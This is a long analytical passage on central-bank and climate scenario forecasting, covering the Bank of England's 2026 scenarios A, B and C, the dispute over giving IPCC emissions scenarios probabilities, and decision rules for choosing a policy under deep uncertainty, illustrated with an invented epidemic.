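UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above anything the Bank had projected a year earlier. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his April 2024 report, Bernanke recommended dropping the fan chart, arguing that it had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He wanted the Bank to keep publishing the central forecast based on market interest rates but put less emphasis on it, and to publish alongside it selected scenarios showing what might go wrong and how the committee would respond.

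Taylor disagrees with Bernanke about the fan chart. In Taylor's view, it got its poor reputation mainly because its central forecast and tilt were sometimes wrong, and because the Bank mixed statistics on past errors with the committee's judgement. A single line without a fan may look more precise than it is, and even an ordinary error then damages the Bank's credibility. The experiments by McMahon and colleagues lend this some support, since people who had seen a fan chart stayed closer to the Bank's forecast after a bad miss. Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, has warned that readers shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the central case.

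The Bank has taken only part of Bernanke's advice. It added scenarios, but its reports of July and November 2026 still contained fan charts.

In January 2026 the Bank published its first Forecast Evaluation Report. According to Taylor, the report found that errors after the pandemic were large by historical standards. The largest was in the August 2021 forecast for the last quarter of 2022, and the report found that much of it was explained by changes in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, along with other global factors. The evaluators compared the energy prices, interest rates, exchange rates and government spending plans that the Bank had assumed with the actual ones, then ran the differences through the models behind the original forecast.

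Suppose, as a made-up example, that the Bank had projected inflation of 2.5% and the outcome was 10.5%. If the same models give 7.5% when run with the actual energy prices and other conditions, then the Bank's assumptions about those conditions account for five of the eight percentage points of error, and something else accounts for the other three.

The Bank's calculation is a version of the reruns that Howerton and Lessler describe for epidemic models, and it has the same limits. It shows how the models would have done with perfect knowledge of energy prices, which no forecaster has. Taylor makes much the same point, comparing judging the forecast by what became known later to marking homework with the wrong answer key. The evaluation also shows some miscalibration in the standard models, which understated how strongly global prices would feed into British ones. The evaluators ran the rise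 in other countries' export prices through the models in the standard way, then added a separate estimate for the extra effect those prices had in this episode.

If much of the forecast error comes from an assumption that nobody can get right, an obvious response is to show several versions of that assumption. Only weeks after the evaluation appeared, the Bank had to decide whether to do this.

### Scenarios A, B and C

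In February 2026 the Bank expected inflation to fall to about 2% in the spring and stay there. Then war broke out in the Middle East, and Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, reached $119 a barrel on 31 March. Brent averaged $100 in the 15 working days before the Bank completed its April projections, compared with $64 before the February report. Reuters (2026) reported on 30 April that the Bank had moved away from a single forecast because of uncertainty caused by the Iran war.

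The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) distinguished three ways that higher energy prices raise inflation. The direct effect is on petrol prices, which rise within a month, and household energy bills, which take three to six months. Indirect effects occur over 3 to 24 months, as costs rise for other businesses, such as food producers. Second-round effects arise if workers then win higher wages and firms raise prices to protect their profits. These take one to three years and can keep inflation high after energy prices have stopped rising.

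Many studies find that a change in interest rates affects inflation most after 18 to 24 months. By then the direct effect of an energy shock has usually disappeared from the annual figures or reversed. The committee therefore had to decide how hard to act against second-round effects that had not yet appeared and might never appear.

The scenarios differed mainly in their energy prices and in the strength of these second-round effects.

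| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price, peak and end of period | $108, then $72 | $108, then $81 | $130, then $92 |
| Gas price per therm, peak and end of period | 114p, then about 60p | 114p, then 86p | 211p, then 104p |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% at the end of 2026 | 3.7% at the end of 2026 | 6.2% in early 2027 |
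| Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In scenario A, energy prices followed the futures curves, and households cut spending by more than in past shocks because they wanted to save more. Weak demand then stopped workers and firms from pushing up wages and prices. In scenario B, energy prices followed the futures curves for six months, then ran halfway between the curves and a constant price. Bank staff used a model of inflation that Bernanke had developed with the economist Olivier Blanchard to estimate the second-round effects, which added about 0.2 percentage points to inflation in the second year.

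For Scenario C, staff chose a path for energy prices near the top of the range implied by the options market. Options are contracts that pay out if prices pass a certain level, so the prices of these contracts imply odds for future energy prices. Staff also changed the Bank's main forecasting model so that people's memory of high inflation in 2022 had more influence on wages and prices.

All three scenarios used the same market path for interest rates, which peaked at 4.2% in 2027. This made the scenarios easy to compare but unrealistic, because the committee would not stick to that path if inflation were heading above 6%. In a separate calculation for scenario C, staff raised Bank Rate to about 5.25% by early 2027. Inflation then peaked lower and returned to target sooner, but the economy was weaker and the risk of recession greater. The Bank pointed out that such calculations assume the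 committee knows which scenario is coming.

The Bank still published its usual six-month inflation forecast, which put inflation at 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from the 2.0% it had expected in February. Forecasters know much more about the next six months than about later periods, because petrol prices are visible every week and the energy regulator's cap on household bills follows wholesale prices with a delay. But the forecast depended on energy prices following the futures curves. The Bank described it as consistent with scenarios A and B and said inflation would be higher in scenario C, so the forecast was less separate from the scenarios than the report's layout suggested.

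On 29 April the committee voted 8–1 to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%. The dissenting member wanted 4%. The majority thought that rising unemployment and weak demand would limit second-round effects, and noted that borrowing had already become more expensive because markets expected higher rates. Scenarios A and B supported holding, since inflation returned to 2% or slightly below in both. The committee could not dismiss Scenario C, but it could wait to see whether its conditions developed. The published reasoning does not show that the scenarios changed the vote, and a central projection between A and B might well have led to the same decision.

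### Taylor's case for keeping a centre

Eight weeks later, Taylor gave a speech defending the central forecast, despite his criticisms of how the Bank had built it. He called scenarios "a complement not a substitute". He argued that because Bank staff build each scenario by changing something in a baseline, an error in the baseline spreads to all of them. Households, firms and investors also need some idea of the most likely path to interpret new information, he said, and if the Bank does not supply one, traders and commentators will. He added that the uncertainty remains whether or not the Bank shows it in a fan chart.

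He then worked out what the traditional projection would have looked like in April and named it scenario T. It combined the futures curves for energy with the Bank's usual judgement about second-round effects. He also discussed scenario M, which his colleague Megan Greene had presented. Scenario M combined the energy prices of B with wage and price effects in proportion to those of C. The five scenarios fit into a grid.

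| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Usual judgement | Stronger effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures curves | A | T | |
| More persistent shock | | B | M |
| Severe shock | | | C |

The three published scenarios lie on the diagonal of the grid, so both factors change between A and B and again between B and C. Inflation peaks 2.5 percentage points higher in C than in B, but readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from more expensive energy and how much from wages and prices. The US Scenario Modeling Hub avoided this problem in its vaccination round by including a scenario for every combination of its factors.

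Taylor showed the paths for all nine combinations and concluded that the energy shock accounts for most of what happens in the first year, while the strength of second-round effects matters mainly in the second and third. Data from the first 12 months can therefore reveal little about which column the economy is in. Taylor also acknowledged a good reason for staying on the diagonal. A large energy shock may itself cause strong second-round effects, which would make a severe shock without them unlikely.

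He also complained that the three scenarios looked equally likely. A, B and T were all near the middle of the range of likely outcomes, but staff had placed C at roughly the 95th percentile of energy prices implied by the options market, which means about a one in twenty chance of still higher prices. A reader who gave each scenario a one-third chance would expect inflation to peak at 4.5% on average. With illustrative weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, the average is 3.9%. The percentile applies only to energy prices, not to scenario C as a whole, which also requires strong second-round effects. Whether the Bank should attach probabilities to its scenarios is part of a wider dispute, but even a rough label such as "severe but unlikely" would have prevented the worst misreading.

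### The case for leaving it out

The Bank's April report justified the change by citing how hard it had been to forecast inflation during large, persistent cost shocks. It also warned that futures curves might understate the disruption to energy supplies. This is a serious problem for scenario T, because a traditional central projection would have followed those curves anyway. During a war, such a projection mostly reflects the prices traders were paying for oil in the three weeks before the Bank completed its work.

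Publishing scenarios without a central forecast also suits a committee whose members disagree. Each member could explain in the minutes how they had taken the three scenarios into account, without endorsing a shared best guess. To set interest rates, the committee needed to know what would change its decision, and a single forecast path shows little about that. Taylor accepts that scenarios avoid the false precision of a single path, and says that the reaction to the April report was mostly positive.

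Taylor's claim that every scenario must start from a central case describes how the Bank's staff work, but it is not true of scenarios in general. The US hub's teams calculated four futures directly from their assumptions, and none was the main one. Even where staff need a baseline, the Bank need not publish it or believe it to be the most likely path. Taylor's argument about a vacuum is harder to answer, because pension funds and wage negotiators have to use some number for next year's inflation, and three scenarios without weights leave them to choose their own.

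Other institutions have usually kept some kind of main case. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Central Bank (ECB) published a baseline in March 2022 alongside two scenarios that were more severe. In April 2025, when sudden changes to American tariffs had made its usual baseline hard to defend, the International Monetary Fund relabelled its main numbers a "reference forecast" and added alternatives. The Bank of Canada went further that month by publishing two tariff scenarios and no base forecast, but it returned to a base forecast in October. The Bank of England's own precedent, in May 2020, was a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic. Taylor notes that it was still central in the sense that it was the committee's best guess.

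Taylor thinks the Bank could learn from some of these institutions. The ECB maintains a library of scenarios and continually reviews it, so its staff do not have to design them in a hurry when a crisis begins. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, publishes its own path for interest rates instead of using the market's. Doing the same would remove one of the assumptions that distorted the Bank's projections in 2025.

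### The centre returns

By July the outlook seemed calmer. Inflation had fallen to 2.6% in June, and oil averaged $78 a barrel in the three weeks before the Bank completed its projections. The United States and Iran had signed a memorandum of understanding, although it had since broken down. The Bank of England's July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again contained a central projection, in which inflation peaked at about 3.2% at the end of the year. A majority of the committee considered this projection a reasonable baseline.

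The Bank published a milder and an adverse scenario alongside its central projection. The milder scenario used the lower energy prices that had followed the memorandum, and the adverse scenario assumed oil prices about 30% higher than in the central projection. Staff had also developed a way to check whether a set of scenarios covers a reasonable range, by comparing the set with a reference distribution of outcomes. The Bank said that outcomes worse than the adverse scenario, such as April's scenario C, were possible but less likely.

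The scenarios showed that inflation was more likely to be far above the central projection than far below it. The fan chart did not show this, because its shape came only from past forecast errors. For the third quarter of 2027, inflation was 2.4% in the milder scenario, 2.6% in the central projection and 4.1% in the adverse scenario. The committee held Bank Rate at 3.75% again, but by 6–3, with the minority voting for a rise.

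After the July report, renewed fighting, attacks on shipping and low stocks pushed energy prices up again. Oil averaged $108 a barrel in the 15 working days to 27 October, and gas futures were about 65% higher than before that report. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) raised the central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 to 4.0%, from 2.1% in July. The committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate to 4%, and the remaining member wanted 4.25%.

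The July report's adverse scenario showed inflation of about 4% in late 2027, so readers had some warning. But anyone who had planned around the central line alone would have been badly misled within four months. The main cause of the error, as in 2022, was a change in energy prices that the futures curves had not reflected.

The November report kept the same format but changed the alternative scenarios. In an adverse inflation scenario, which assumed even higher energy prices and stronger second-round effects, inflation was 5.5% at the end of 2027. In a weaker demand scenario, it was 3.6%. This scenario used the same energy prices as the central projection, so readers could see the effect of weaker demand without allowing for cheaper oil. The Bank had in effect moved at least this scenario off the diagonal that Taylor criticised.

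### How April's numbers compare

Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026) gives the latest official inflation figure. Readers can compare the April report with this figure, the Bank's later data and its November projections.

| | April 2026 report | Outcome or later projection |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation in June | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Inflation in the third quarter | 3.3% | 3.1% in August, 3.5% in September |
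| Services inflation in September | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Food inflation in September | 4.6% | 0.9% in October |
| Inflation at the end of 2026 | 3.6% in A, 3.7% in B | 3.6% in October; 3.8% projected for the fourth quarter |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 | 2.9% in A, 3.2% in B, 5.6% in C | 4.9% projected |

The six-month forecast looks accurate for September, but partly because two errors offset each other, as in England's reopening models in 2021. It was too high in June, when prices of many goods and services were rising more slowly than expected. Food was the largest surprise. Financial News (2026) reports that annual food inflation was down to 0.9% in October. Food makes up roughly a tenth of the price index, so overestimating food inflation by nearly four points adds about 0.4 points to the forecast for total inflation. The forecast was too low for fuel. Futures curves in April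 had implied that oil would soon become cheaper, but diesel reached a record price in October.

Inflation has so far stayed close to scenarios A and B, and for much of the spring it was below both. The paths are now expected to separate. In the November projection, inflation in the second quarter of 2027 is about 70% of the way from B to C. Much of the projected increase comes from household energy bills, which lag wholesale prices. The regulator's cap on a typical annual bill was £1,723 in the last quarter of 2026, and the Bank expected it to rise to about £2,150 in January. Martin Sartorius of the Confederation of British Industry told Xinhua that inflation would probably peak above 4% early in 2027.

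The April range therefore still contains the expected outcome, while a traditional central projection would probably have missed it by a wide margin. Taylor's scenario T ran between A and B, which implies about 3% for the second quarter of 2027, nearly two percentage points below the November figure. This supports the decision to publish C, but it is weaker evidence against publishing a central projection, since the Bank could have shown T and C together, as it did with their equivalents in July. The November figure is also a projection, and the Bank based it on an October average oil price well above the $89 or so a barrel that Financial News quoted for Brent on 18 November.

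All three April scenarios were too pessimistic about the economy. In each, unemployment rose to at least 5.5% during 2027. In November, after unexpectedly strong growth over the summer, the Bank projected 5.0% for the end of 2027. The scenarios differed in energy prices and in how wages and prices responded, but all included a marked rise in unemployment, so none combined high energy prices with a resilient economy. That combination was one of the committee's reasons for raising rates in November.

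Second-round effects have hardly appeared. Inflation excluding energy, food, alcohol and tobacco was 2.8% in October, and the Bank found little sign that the energy shock had spread to wages. On energy prices, the economy has moved from the top row of Taylor's grid towards the bottom, but so far it still appears to be in the left-hand column. The Bank did not publish a scenario with that combination in April. The Bank estimates that second-round effects take one to three years to emerge, so the committee raised rates before it could know whether they would.

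## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The Bank of England did not say how likely its severe scenario C was. Climate scientists have argued about the same omission for 25 years. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100. Modellers had used six computer models to produce them from four storylines, which differed, for example, in how global or regional the world economy became. The IPCC explained that scenarios suit systems that are inherently unpredictable or poorly understood, and it gave none of the 40 a probability.

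### The exchange of 2001

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected. His argument, which van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008) recount in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, has three premises:

1. To decide how to respond to a risk, officials need to know how likely the harm is as well as how bad it would be.
2. Officials who receive scenarios without probabilities will assume some anyway.
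3. Experts' probabilities, though subjective, would be better than the officials' own.

Experts should therefore supply the probabilities. The IPCC's (2007) summary of the debate also supports the third premise, on the grounds that experts have established techniques for controlling the known biases in such judgements.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, disagreed. Grübler and Nakićenović (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, wanted scientists to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was likeliest. Their argument also has three premises:

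1. Emissions over a century depend on choices that people have yet to make, and may make differently because of what the scenarios show.
2. There is no record of similar centuries from which to estimate how often each path occurs.
3. A probability without such a basis is only opinion, and it hides how little the experts know.

Experts should therefore leave the probabilities out.

Schneider's second premise soon found support. To estimate the probability of different amounts of warming, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the IPCC's emissions scenarios as equally likely. This is a strong assumption, because if modellers run one storyline 15 times and another five times, equal weighting makes the first storyline three times as likely only because it received more attention.

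The third premise is less secure. Experts tend to overestimate the probability of detailed stories, such as emissions scenarios. Lempert, Nakićenović and colleagues add in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004) that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty, and that officials find expert probabilities most credible when they fit the officials' own values. But Schneider needed only to show that experts would estimate probabilities better than officials, and these criticisms don't show that experts would do worse.

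Scenarios can carry probabilities even without observed frequencies. Schneider argued that scientists often have to estimate probabilities they can't measure for natural systems too. For example, they publish probabilities for climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, although nobody has observed repeated doublings. These probabilities express how strongly the evidence supports each value. An expert can form a similar judgement about coal use in 2080, though with much less evidence. The more important difference is that governments can deliberately change emissions but not climate sensitivity.

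### A probability for one's own decision

Telling a government that there is a 30% chance it will tax carbon doesn't help it decide whether to do so, though the same figure could be useful to a car manufacturer planning its next factory. Kucharski gives the similar example of a poker player, who has no use for a prediction that they will fold.

Emissions are therefore a choice for some readers and an unknown for others, as vaccination was in the US hub's scenarios. Suppose climate models give a 5% chance that the sea will overtop a town's wall by 2100 if world emissions are low, 20% if they are medium and 60% if they are high. Diplomats negotiating a climate treaty need to see the three figures separately, because the differences between them show what the treaty could achieve. The town's engineer cannot influence world emissions and needs a single figure. If scientists give the low, medium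 and high scenarios weights of 30%, 60% and 10%, the overall chance is 19.5%. If they supply no weights and the engineer counts the scenarios equally, the overall chance is 28%.

National governments are in between. Britain produces less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide, so a British minister can treat most of the total as an unknown, though diplomacy has some effect on it. The IPCC writes for all governments, which together do control emissions. Its refusal to give probabilities makes sense for that audience but does little to help the engineer or investors. The EDHEC Climate Institute argues that investors price assets by their expected future cash flows, which they can't calculate without probabilities.

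Schneider himself made this distinction when speaking to people who could change emissions. In *The Case for Climate Change Action* (2003), his testimony to a US Senate committee, he compared a future that relied heavily on fossil fuels with one of rapid innovation in clean technology. He gave climate sensitivity a 10% chance of being 1.1°C or less, a 50% chance of being above 2.0°C, and a 10% chance of being above 6.8°C. With a sensitivity of 2.0°C, warming passed 3.5°C before 2100 only in the fossil-fuel future. With a sensitivity of 6.8°C, it did so in both. He gave no probabilities for the two futures, and called the difference between them a "policy lever" that the senators' bill could help to move. However, he considered assigning probabilities to emissions the next step for researchers.

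### How the climate panel handles uncertainty

The IPCC has settled on a similar division. It gives probabilities for the climate's response where the evidence allows, but not for emissions. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) traces how this came about. The panel's first report, in 1990, used four simple scenarios and labelled the one with the highest emissions "business as usual". For the third report, in 2001, Schneider and a colleague wrote guidance that tied words to numbers, so that "medium confidence", for example, meant a probability of 33% to 67%. Since 2010 the guidance has used one scale for probability, on which "likely" means at least 66%, and another for confidence in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

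The IPCC now typically states that if emissions follow a given pathway, warming will very likely be within a given range. In the earlier formula for turning scenarios into a forecast, the IPCC provides P(y | x), the probability of an outcome in a scenario, but not w, the probability of the scenario itself.

The IPCC also drew on methods designed for deep uncertainty. Its 2001 report advised governments to look for the best course in the near term, given what they did and did not know, instead of the best course for the next hundred years. In a 2004 essay, Lempert and Nakićenović urged it to go further by starting with the policies, finding the conditions in which each would fail, and only then asking how likely those conditions were. Analysts usually estimate probabilities first and then rank policies. A 2012 special report on extreme weather encouraged IPCC authors to include information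 that mattered for decisions even when they had little confidence in it. The 2021–23 assessment was the first to define deep uncertainty in its glossary.

*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* attributes the change to a shift in what governments were asking. At first they mainly wanted to know how serious climate change was. Later they asked what to do about it, which required estimates of flooding in particular valleys or the future cost of new technologies, and such estimates are much less reliable. The account is sympathetic, since most of the paper's authors had also written parts of IPCC reports and it recommends that the panel use these methods more.

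The latest assessment gave probabilities for the sea-level processes that scientists understand reasonably well. It separately described how ice sheets might collapse rapidly, which scientists understand poorly, and how much the sea might rise as a result. This approach lets coastal planners see the extra danger without mistaking a guess about ice for a measured probability.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

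For the IPCC's fifth assessment, in 2013–14, researchers designed four emissions pathways and named them after the radiative forcing each would reach in 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, reached 8.5 watts per square metre, more than twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Its designers assumed a large population, slow technical progress, no climate policy and enormous growth in coal use. Estimates in Hausfather (2026), *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, put the resulting warming at about 4.9°C by 2100.

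RCP8.5 was near the top of the range even for a world without climate policy. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* gives an average of about 3.5°C for later no-policy scenarios. But RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways that assumed no climate policy, so readers could easily mistake it for what would happen without such policy, and then for where the world was heading. Many studies of climate impacts called it "business as usual". The habit predated RCP8.5. In his 2009 article *The worst-case scenario*, Schneider himself used the phrase for the most fossil-intensive of the IPCC's earlier scenarios.

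Critics said the pathway had never been a reasonable guide to where emissions were going. Roger Pielke Jr. (2026), one of the most persistent, credits a 1995 paper by Jesse Ausubel with an early warning in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* Ausubel pointed out that carbon released per unit of energy had been falling since 1900 without any climate policy. A century dominated by coal would have to reverse that trend. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) also complains that the misuse grew because nobody corrected it early.

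Defenders of RCP8.5 gave two main arguments. The first, that planners need to know about the worst case, justifies running RCP8.5 through climate models but not calling it business as usual. Hausfather notes that the highest scenarios were always meant as worst cases, not likely outcomes. The second argument was that actual emissions since 2005 had stayed close to the RCP8.5 pathway. But emissions scenarios differ little in their first decades, so a good match by 2020 was weak evidence about coal use in 2080.

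The dispute eventually reached national politics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group, blames the pathway in *RCP8.5* for misinforming costly regulations. In May 2026 President Donald Trump declared "good riddance" to the pathway in a series of posts. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) judged the posts' claims about the IPCC false.

The history of RCP8.5 is good evidence for Schneider's second premise. Scientists supplied no probabilities, and readers treated a scenario from the top of the range as the most likely one. It is weaker evidence for his third premise, because many of those readers were climate researchers. Experts asked in 2011 might also have given RCP8.5 too high a probability, since few foresaw how cheap solar power would become. Stating that most no-policy scenarios had lower emissions would have prevented much of the confusion without requiring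 anyone to agree on a probability.

### The scenarios that replace it

In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for climate models published a new set of seven for the IPCC's seventh assessment. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, have "become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Hausfather calculated how the climate would change under the seven new scenarios.

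| Scenario | Main assumption | CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, with 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6 to 4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2 to 3.9) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then rapid cuts | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1 to 4.0) |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, then cuts | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7 to 3.3) |
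| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3 to 2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Slower cuts, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2 to 2.5) |
| Very low | As little warming above 1.5°C as is plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1 to 2.5) |

SSP5-8.5 had about 7,600 billion tonnes over the same period, twice as much as the new High scenario, and 4.7°C of warming. Hausfather estimates that today's policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5, but attributes only about 0.7°C of that to real progress. The rest arises because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely outcome. Extreme warming is still possible under the new High scenario, whose range extends to 4.4°C if the climate proves very sensitive.

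The designers also dropped scenarios without any climate policy. Each new scenario starts from current policies, which governments then keep, strengthen or weaken. This removes the kind of baseline that readers mistook for a forecast, but also a standard for measuring what climate policy has achieved so far.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still give the new scenarios no probabilities, explaining that researchers disagree on the subjective judgements needed to estimate them. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", so excluding SSP5-8.5 required a rough judgement of probability. They also expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. Their judgement of plausibility depends on the assumption that climate change does no damage to the economy, which is hardest to believe in the High scenario.

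Critics have already challenged the new upper limit. In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026) kept only the scenarios that agreed with recent emissions and near-term energy projections. Their median warming was 2.1°C, and none had a central estimate above 3°C, so this filter would exclude High. The result is useful evidence about the current direction of emissions, but less informative about a later rollback of policy, which High is meant to explore. The median of a collection of scenarios also depends on which futures modellers chose to study, as equal weighting did in 2001, so it isn't an estimate of the most likely outcome.

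The new set may not prevent the old misreading. The designers warn that Medium "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario", but its name and its place in the set make it easy to read as one. On 22 September, three weeks after the emissions data came out, the *New York Times* published an opinion article by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells that called the new results "forecasts". Pielke objected to the word, and the scenario designers' own paper supports him on this point.

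### Partial probabilities

Several proposals would give readers some idea of likelihood without a full set of probabilities. The simplest is to sort scenarios into rough bands, such as "likely" or "very unlikely". A band has to refer to a range of outcomes, because the chance that emissions will follow any one path exactly is almost zero. The designers of the High scenario could say, for example, how likely emissions are to be that high or higher. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* proposes instead comparing the emissions that fit each climate-model scenario with a large set of simulated futures, to estimate how likely the scenarios are relative to each other.

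Probability bands would have prevented the worst misreadings of RCP8.5, but they may be too coarse for the town's engineer. "Unlikely" on the IPCC's scale means any probability up to 33%, which includes both a 25% and a 0.1% chance of high emissions. If the weight on low emissions stays at 30%, the chance that the sea overtops the wall is 25.5% in the first case and 15.5% in the second.

A second option is to give probabilities only for what governments do not control, as Schneider did for the senators. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, conclude that people's reactions to predictions are largely impossible to predict, and suggest combining scenarios with probabilities conditional on each scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2008) tried this for emissions themselves. It is hard to put a probability on economic growth over a century, but easier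 within a storyline in which trade barriers keep falling. The team set ranges for uncertain factors such as growth, population and oil resources to suit each of the IPCC's storylines, then sampled from those ranges in 750 model runs. Without climate policy, emissions over the century came to between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. This spread reflected both differences between the storylines and uncertainty within them.

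This method keeps governments' choices separate from the unknowns, so it suits treaty negotiators well. But someone who can't influence which storyline happens still has to decide how likely each one is.

For that reader, a range of probabilities may be the best compromise. *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* argues that decision-makers fail to distinguish probabilities based on data from those based on opinion, and recommends methods that keep the two separate instead of merging them into one distribution. Suppose experts agree only that the chance of high emissions is between 5% and 25%, and the chance of low emissions is between 20% and 40%. The chance that the sea overtops the town's wall is then between 16% and 27%. Equal weighting gave 28%, slightly above that range.

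If raising the wall is worth the cost whenever the chance exceeds 10%, the town can go ahead even though the experts still disagree. If the threshold is 20%, their disagreement affects the decision, and the engineer can tell them which probabilities to work on. The range is still a judgement, and experts who are overconfident about single numbers will probably make their ranges too narrow as well.

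## Rules for choosing when probabilities are doubtful

A health minister in the first weeks of an epidemic, unlike the engineer planning the town's sea wall, may not have even a range of probabilities that experts accept. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which can lead to different choices from the same figures.

Suppose a new epidemic will be either mild or severe. The minister can impose restrictions now, wait two weeks for data and impose them only if the epidemic proves severe, or do nothing. The invented figures below measure the total harm from illness, deaths, lost income and lost schooling on a single scale.

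| Option | Cost if mild | Cost if severe |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 | 40 |
| Wait two weeks for data | 5 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |

### One decision under three rules

The expected-cost rule multiplies each cost by its probability and picks the option with the lowest total. If p is the probability that the epidemic is severe, the expected costs are:

- act now: 30 + 10p
- wait: 5 + 55p
- do nothing: 100p

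Doing nothing is cheapest when 100p is less than 5 + 55p, that is, when p is below about 0.11. Waiting is cheapest when p is between about 0.11 and 0.56, and acting now is cheapest above that.

The worst-case rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the option whose highest cost is lowest. The highest cost is 40 for acting now, 60 for waiting and 100 for doing nothing, so the rule selects acting now. It doesn't use p.

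Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best option in the same epidemic. The best option in a mild epidemic is to do nothing, which costs 0, and the best option in a severe one is to act now, which costs 40.

| Option | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
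| Act now | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Wait | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The minimax-regret rule selects waiting because acting risks the larger regret. A minister who acts and then sees a mild epidemic has spent 30 unnecessarily, while one who waits and then sees a severe epidemic has lost only 20 through the delay. The worst-case rule leaves out the unnecessary spending because it compares the options only in a severe epidemic.

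### When a rough probability is enough

The expected-cost rule often needs only a rough probability. If the minister's advisers can agree only that the probability of a severe epidemic, p, is between 0.2 and 0.5, waiting has the lowest expected cost across that whole range. They need to agree only on whether p is above about 0.56.

Mistakes close to a threshold also do little harm. Suppose the minister believes p is 0.5 and waits, but the evidence supports 0.6. At 0.6, waiting has an expected loss of 38 and acting has one of 36, so the mistake adds two points.

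Now let the epidemic grow faster, so that waiting two weeks costs 80 in the severe case instead of 60.

| | Slower epidemic | Faster epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing has the lowest expected cost | p below 0.11 | p below 0.20 |
| Acting now has the lowest expected cost | p above 0.56 | p above 0.38 |
| Worst-case rule | Act now | Act now |
| Minimax-regret rule | Wait | Act now |

The minimax-regret rule now favours acting, because the largest regret from waiting has risen to 40, above the 30 from acting. Comparing expected costs no longer settles the choice, because the advisers' probability range of 0.2 to 0.5 includes the new threshold of 0.38.

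The choice changed because of the growth rate, which short-term forecasters can estimate from a few weeks of data, even though nobody has learned anything about how likely a severe epidemic is. A forecast can therefore help decide a question that otherwise depends on scenarios. Maier, Guillaume and colleagues (2016), in *An uncertain future, deep uncertainty, scenarios, robustness and adaptation*, describe best estimates, probability ranges and sets of separate futures as complementary, and note that analysts usually combine them to address different parts of a problem.

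All three rules assume that people agree on the costs, but they may dispute the costs as much as the probabilities. If a critic put the harm from restrictions 20 points higher, the cost of acting would rise to 50 or 60. In the original epidemic, the cost of waiting would rise to 80 in the severe case, because the restrictions would still come two weeks later. The threshold for acting would then rise from 0.56 to 0.69.

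### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

A table with two kinds of epidemic assumes that the advisers already know which cases matter. Most real decisions involve many uncertain quantities, and a policy may fail only under a combination that nobody thought to write down. Robust decision making, the method that RAND promotes, uses a computer to find such combinations. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents it as a way to reach better decisions rather than better predictions. An analysis usually has five steps:

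1. Officials and other interested groups agree on their goals, the available options, the uncertain quantities and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts take a proposed policy and run it through thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. A search algorithm finds the conditions that best separate the futures in which the policy fails from those in which it succeeds. This is scenario discovery.
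4. The group compares policies under those conditions, and may ask how likely the conditions would have to be before another policy became the better choice.
5. The analysts revise the policy to deal with its failures and run it again.

Suppose hospitals have 500 patients with the virus and can staff 1,500 beds. The proposed policy is to wait two weeks for data and then impose restrictions. Patient numbers double at a steady pace until the restrictions take effect, and the policy fails if they pass 1,500. The doubling time could be anywhere from 7 to 28 days, and restrictions, once imposed, could take 7 to 21 days to stop the growth. The table shows what happens if the analysts spread their futures evenly over these ranges.

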